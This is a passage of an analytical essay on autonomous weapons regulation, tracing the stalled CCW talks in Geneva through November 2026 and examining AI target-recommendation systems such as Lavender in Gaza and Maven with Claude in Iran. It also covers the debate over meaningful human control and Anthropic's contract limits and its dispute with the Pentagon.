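Castellanos-Jankiewicz answers that a rule nobody can enforce does little. Once an enemy jams a drone's signals, nobody can check what it detected or why it attacked, which adds to the accountability gap that Dawes describes. This supports Castellanos-Jankiewicz's proposal to put duties on states and manufacturers. It supports a ban less clearly, since a court would have just as much trouble establishing what a prohibited drone had done.

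Schwarz and Dorsey also dispute the claim that autonomous weapons are necessary because they are inevitable. Proponents of this claim argue that the parts are cheap and easy to buy, so other countries will build the weapons and any country without them will fall behind. Schwarz and Dorsey reply that a state must follow international humanitarian law whatever its enemy does, and that obeying the law is part of what makes military force legitimate. Both points are correct, but a government could accept them and still build the weapons, because no law yet prohibits them as a class. Schwarz and Dorsey then reverse the argument and suggest that binding rules are inevitable because they are necessary. This is a poor prediction, since many necessary treaties do not exist.

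Their proposal implies a better reply, that states can restrict how armies use a weapon even if everybody is going to have it. Nvidia's Jetson Orin module supports the premise about cheap parts. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot trace what resellers do with it, so a treaty that depended on keeping components away from armies would fail. Banning certain targets would not require control over components.

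### How one state can block a mandate

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has five protocols, each about a particular kind of weapon or its remains. A protocol on autonomous weapons would go through roughly these steps:

1. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses the subject and adopts a report.
2. A meeting of all the parties, such as the review conference held every five years, adopts a mandate to negotiate.
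3. The parties negotiate the text and adopt it.
4. Each government decides whether to join.

The first three steps require consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can stop the process by objecting. A government that opposes a protocol is better off objecting early than waiting for the fourth step and not joining, because everyone else could still judge its weapons by the protocol's standard. Toby Walsh's case for a ban relies on that kind of stigma.

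Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is nearly right, because the protocol the parties added in 2003 is mostly about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### From 2014 to the summer of 2026

Diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. According to UN News (2025), nobody was using such weapons at the time. They held a second informal meeting in April 2015, three months before Walsh's open letter. The GGE took over the talks in 2017.

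By December 2021, when the CCW held its sixth review conference, many states wanted a ban, while Russia and the United States preferred a non-binding code of conduct. Klare (2022) reports in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that Russia and other opponents had stopped the GGE from submitting a report on its work. The conference gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In a December 2021 update to the Libya article, Dawes wrote that the conference "might have been the last chance to head off an arms race". Walsh had said four years earlier that the race was already under way, and people also described the next review conference as a last chance.

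When the conference ended, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to consider forums outside the CCW. The obvious alternative is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Opponents of nuclear weapons got their ban treaty through the Assembly, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Schwarz and Dorsey find "signs of political momentum" in the Assembly, where 156 states voted in November 2025 for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The month suggests that this vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly. The resolution, as they quote it, "draws attention to the serious challenges and concerns" that the weapons raise, and a government can vote for that without wanting a treaty. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting to negotiate one. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, which is a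 majority of its members, but the CCW works by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations there.

On 25 August 2026, a day after the Times published its story about Zaporizhzhia, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for binding rules. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously. If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, Ukraine had already used machines in this way in 2024.

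The GGE met the following week, and Schwarz and Dorsey published their article during the session. They hoped for a text that could become the basis of negotiations. The experts adopted one in the early hours of 5 September, after three years of work. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, says that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

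Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The omission of predictability is the most serious, because half of the proposed prohibition is a ban on unpredictable weapons, and states can hardly base that ban on a text that does not mention predictability.

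### The review conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia delayed it on the first day by objecting to the agenda. Foulkes (2026) reports in *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. At the conference's midpoint, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

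The most detailed account of what happened next is by Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter on the laws of war plainly favours a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it changed:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
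| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority had thus given up a guaranteed treaty before the last argument began. Even so, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, and the United States did help weaken the text during the week, but in Løvold's account of the final hours only Russia refuses.

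The two governments' reasons for opposition are harder to determine, because Foulkes and Løvold quote neither of them. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report published in The New Indian Express, doesn't quote them either and describes them only as reluctant to accept constraints. Michael Klare, writing after the 2021 conference, attributed their resistance to their own ambitious plans for using autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal notes that opponents of a treaty generally argue in public that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Both explanations could be true. The Friday text, which would mostly have codified existing law, looks like an attempt to address the public argument, but the attempt failed.

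The states gave themselves two years to produce the instrument and left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a watered-down mandate. The campaigners are closer to the truth. In 2021 the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". After five years of talks, they have only replaced "possible measures" with "an instrument" and added a deadline.

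The word "instrument" has some value, since it at least means a document that states would have to draft. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. This is the same two-part proposal, although its wording had disappeared from the mandate. But Russia or the United States can block the result in 2028 just as easily.

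Schwarz and Dorsey had written that the international community was "ideally placed to start negotiations soon". After the conference, Schwarz called the result a "damp squib" and said it put the viability of the current negotiating framework in question. The two had also written that a binding treaty was possible "even if some states resist it". That is true only of a treaty made outside the CCW, because the CCW works by consensus, a rule their article does not explain.

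The Conversation does not seem to have published a later article on the outcome.

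## AI that recommends targets and the dispute over human control

The Geneva talks do not cover decision support software, which armies already use on a large scale to propose targets. In April 2024, Natasha Karner, on The Conversation, and Schwarz, in *Gaza war*, described how the Israeli army reportedly used such software in Gaza. Both articles rely on +972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six Israeli intelligence officers spoke anonymously.

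### Three programs in Gaza

The officers described a program called Lavender, which picked out people, and another called Where's Daddy?, which found them at home. A third program, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), marks buildings instead of people. For a low-ranking suspect in the early weeks of the war, the process went roughly like this:

1. The army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for others who resembled them.
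2. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. The army set the score above which a person became a target.
4. An officer checked that the target was a man, on the assumption that neither group has women in its military wing.
5. Where's Daddy? tracked the man and alerted an officer when he entered his family's home.
6. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit and usually chose an unguided bomb.

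Karner writes that Lavender loosened the criteria for targets, and Schwarz writes that one of its key equations seemed to be "male equals militant". According to the officers, people did both. The army decided to target low-ranking members, and the human part of the process was checking the target's sex. That check could catch Lavender's mistakes only when Lavender had flagged a woman.

The Israeli army denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It told +972 that no such kill list exists and that an analyst must independently verify each target.

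The denial that AI is involved is hard to believe. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The organization also confirmed that the army has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but it could not document when or where the army had used any of these tools. It is less clear how carefully officers checked the names. The Guardian's report relies on the same six sources, so it is not independent confirmation. The army's rules may well require a proper check, but officers may still have skipped it.

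Lavender reportedly marked up to 37,000 people, and one officer spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, as the officers estimated, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. These figures illustrate the scale but don't count deaths, because nothing suggests that the army bombed everyone on the list, and the bombs also killed relatives and neighbours who were never on it.

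The 10% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. If the sample was 300, the number of wrong names could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 through sampling error alone. The check covered only whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, and someone who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers. On days when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold, which would normally produce more errors. The share of names that were not lawful targets could have been well over a tenth.

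### Who set the limit on civilian deaths?

Two years later, Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, wrote that Lavender and the Gospel "have been programmed to accept up to 100 civilian casualties", and occasionally more, for one suspected Hamas combatant. That is not what the officers told +972 Magazine. They said that the army set the limits, which depended heavily on the target's rank:

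| Target | Civilian deaths the army reportedly accepted |
|---|---|
| Low-ranking member, before this war | None |
| Low-ranking member, early in this war | 15 or 20, by different accounts, and 5 for a time |
| Commander of the Shuja'iya battalion, December 2023 | More than 100 |
| Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, October 2023 | About 300 |

The officers gave figures as high as 100 deaths only for senior commanders, but Jones and Kinsella's account, read alone, suggests that this limit applied to any suspect the software flagged. Other testimony supports the lower figure for junior members. According to an article in the NZ Herald, soldiers told Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, that the limit was about 15 for a low-level member and "exponentially higher" for more senior ones.

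The Conversation's *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza* noted reports that Habsora estimated civilian deaths in advance. But commanders chose the policy on how many deaths to allow, and could have to answer for it. The word "programmed" makes that policy sound like a property of the machine.

### From weeks to seconds

Jones and Kinsella are more useful on the history of the kill chain. In the Second World War, photographing a target and compiling a file on it could take weeks or months. By 1991 this was far too slow, because Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers that could be miles away by the time American radar had located them. The armed Predator drone, which arrived shortly after the attacks of September 2001, made the chain much shorter. It sent back video within seconds and could fire at the target it was watching. In November 2002 the CIA killed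 al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen, Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, in an attack that Jones and Kinsella treat as the start of a new era.

Drones soon produced more video than analysts could watch, and in 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to search it with software. Klare (2026) describes the current Maven system in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Made by the data company Palantir, it combines satellite, drone, radar and communications data on one screen. It suggests targets, the unit best placed to attack them and the weapons to use. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which can help rank targets, review the damage after an attack and produce a new list within minutes.

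The United States used Maven with Claude against Iran from 28 February 2026. In an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each one could have been longer, because many officers work at the same time and the United States already had files on targets in Iran.

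Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, "one every 3.6 seconds", and suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that it was reached. Cooper said only that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. One person making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, but a hundred people sharing them would have six minutes for each.

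According to a Bloomberg figure that Schwarz quotes, an operator using Maven could sign off 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, and other counts are as high as about 175. Jones and Kinsella mention the strike in their article about AI and speed. They do not claim that AI caused it, though a reader could easily infer that it did. Lindsay suggested it could have been an intelligence failure.

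The evidence for an intelligence failure is now strong. The school was once part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, and The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The American targeting records were out of date. In March, officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings came from the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If the sources are right, officials ignored the software's warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias.

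AI's role has looked larger since September, when Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026) lists the inquiry's findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, though the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October.

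AI probably contributed to the strike, but nobody has shown that the school would have been safe without it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that AI turned bad intelligence into an attack faster and left less opportunity to check it, though it did not necessarily create that intelligence. This fits what Bloomberg reported. The records would have been dangerous even without AI. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that files had gone years without review, although the agency's rules required one every three to five years. Lindsay points out that intelligence mistakes led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven existed.

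### Judgment or a rubber stamp?

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Cooper as saying that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Critics doubt that a person's formal approval of each strike amounts to meaningful human control, though few deny that the approval happens.

In the September 2026 article that Asia Times republished, Schwarz and Dorsey argue that proportionality is a judgment about a particular situation that cannot be reduced to a calculation, and that putting numbers on it only makes the answer look precise. They conclude that people must make this judgment.

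Gaza is a good example of what worries critics of AI targeting. Officers reportedly allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every low-ranking suspect, without assessing each attack separately. But people chose that limit, and they could have applied it just as mechanically to a list typed by hand, so requiring a human to decide does not ensure that the human exercises judgment.

Jones and Kinsella fear that people will rubber-stamp what the software recommends, and some testimony supports them. One officer who used Lavender claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Schwarz quotes an American officer who was learning to use Maven and described agreeing with its conclusions as "Accept. Accept, Accept".

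Lindsay disagrees, arguing that AI improves prediction, or generating new data from existing data, but that people must still judge what to predict and what to do with the prediction. These judgments depend on values that AI systems do not have. Lindsay therefore thinks that AI is making people more important in war, and that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does.

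According to the officers, Lavender's score was a prediction, and people decided who counted as a militant, where to set the threshold, whether to bomb family homes and how many civilians could die. The experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* blamed human decisions for the killing.

People can become more important in war, as Lindsay says, and still exercise less control over each attack, so the worry about rubber-stamping remains. Commanders made those judgments for thousands of people at a time. Each individual got only a score and a quick check that he was a man, whereas humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target.

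Lax rules and the software made each other more dangerous, so it is also misleading to ask which mattered more. Before the war, the Israeli army did not routinely track low-ranking Hamas members, so permissive rules alone could not have produced tens of thousands of names. Under its old rules, which allowed no civilian deaths for such targets, the army could not have bombed nearly as many homes, even with Lavender. It could also have used the time Lavender saved to check names, but according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the evidence suggests that it used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

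The dispute is partly about when humans must exercise control. The United States and Britain prefer a life-cycle view of control over weapons. If that view also applied to decision support, testing Lavender on a sample and setting a threshold would count as human control. This would not satisfy Ingvild Bode, who wants human judgment in each decision to use force. Woodcock and Dorsey, whose position is closer to Bode's, defend what they call friction, the delays in targeting that give people room to doubt, verify and assess the law.

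Bode's standard works better for a family home than for a mobile missile launcher that will be gone in minutes. Waiting an hour to strike the home does the attacker little harm, and a mistake can kill everyone inside. An army could reasonably use a faster process for the launcher, but that would not justify spending only 20 seconds on the home.

### What evidence would settle it?

Review times get the most attention, but they mean little without details of the target and what analysts already knew about it. Twenty seconds may be enough to approve an attack on a tank that analysts have watched all morning, but it is not enough to establish that a man belongs to Hamas.

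Rejection rates would be more useful. If a system is wrong about a tenth of the time, careful reviewers should reject about one name in ten, and reviewers who reject almost none are approving its mistakes. An army could also test its reviewers by adding known false targets to the list in an exercise and counting how many they catch. Good results would be a strong answer to Jones and Kinsella.

Investigators would also need to know what reviewers could see. A reviewer who sees only a score cannot find an error behind it. Lavender's users reportedly did not have to look at the raw intelligence. In Minab, a reviewer with a recent satellite image might have noticed that the building no longer belonged to the base.

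Researchers could test Lindsay's view by comparing attacks before and after a change in the rules while the software stayed the same. There may have been such a change in Gaza. One officer said the limit for junior suspects fell from 15 to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and then rose again. The officer's account is slight evidence that the rules mattered a great deal, but the army's strike records from those weeks would be much better evidence.

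The US military may not have records of which strikes used AI. Jones and Kinsella describe a US air strike in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but the military has since said that it has "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved in any particular attack. If that is true, the military cannot work out how often its reviewers reject a bad AI recommendation.

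Accuracy figures are scarce too. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are too old to describe the system that American forces used in Iran.

### What Anthropic's limits leave out

Companies that supply AI can also restrict how armies use it. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept that wording, but the company refused.

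Schwarz and Renic (2026), in *When AI meets the military*, published just before the deadline, credit Anthropic for apparently resisting, but point out that its policy does not mention the many ways AI can inform, speed up or multiply attacks without being a fully autonomous weapon. The war in Iran, which began a day after the deadline, showed how much the policy left out. According to Fortune (2026), the US military reportedly used Claude in the attack, even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. Using Claude to rank targets does not breach the limit on autonomous weapons as long as an officer makes the decision.

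A company could write stricter terms, such as requiring a record of every recommendation and who approved it. But it would have trouble checking compliance on classified networks, and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to "any lawful use", and Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that its model Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that American forces attacked within 96 hours.

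In March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic went to court, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

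Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

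The court had apparently not decided by early December 2026, so the September ruling still stood. The case is about whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, not about how officers review targets. Even if Anthropic wins, the limits it is defending would allow Claude to keep ranking targets for officers to approve.
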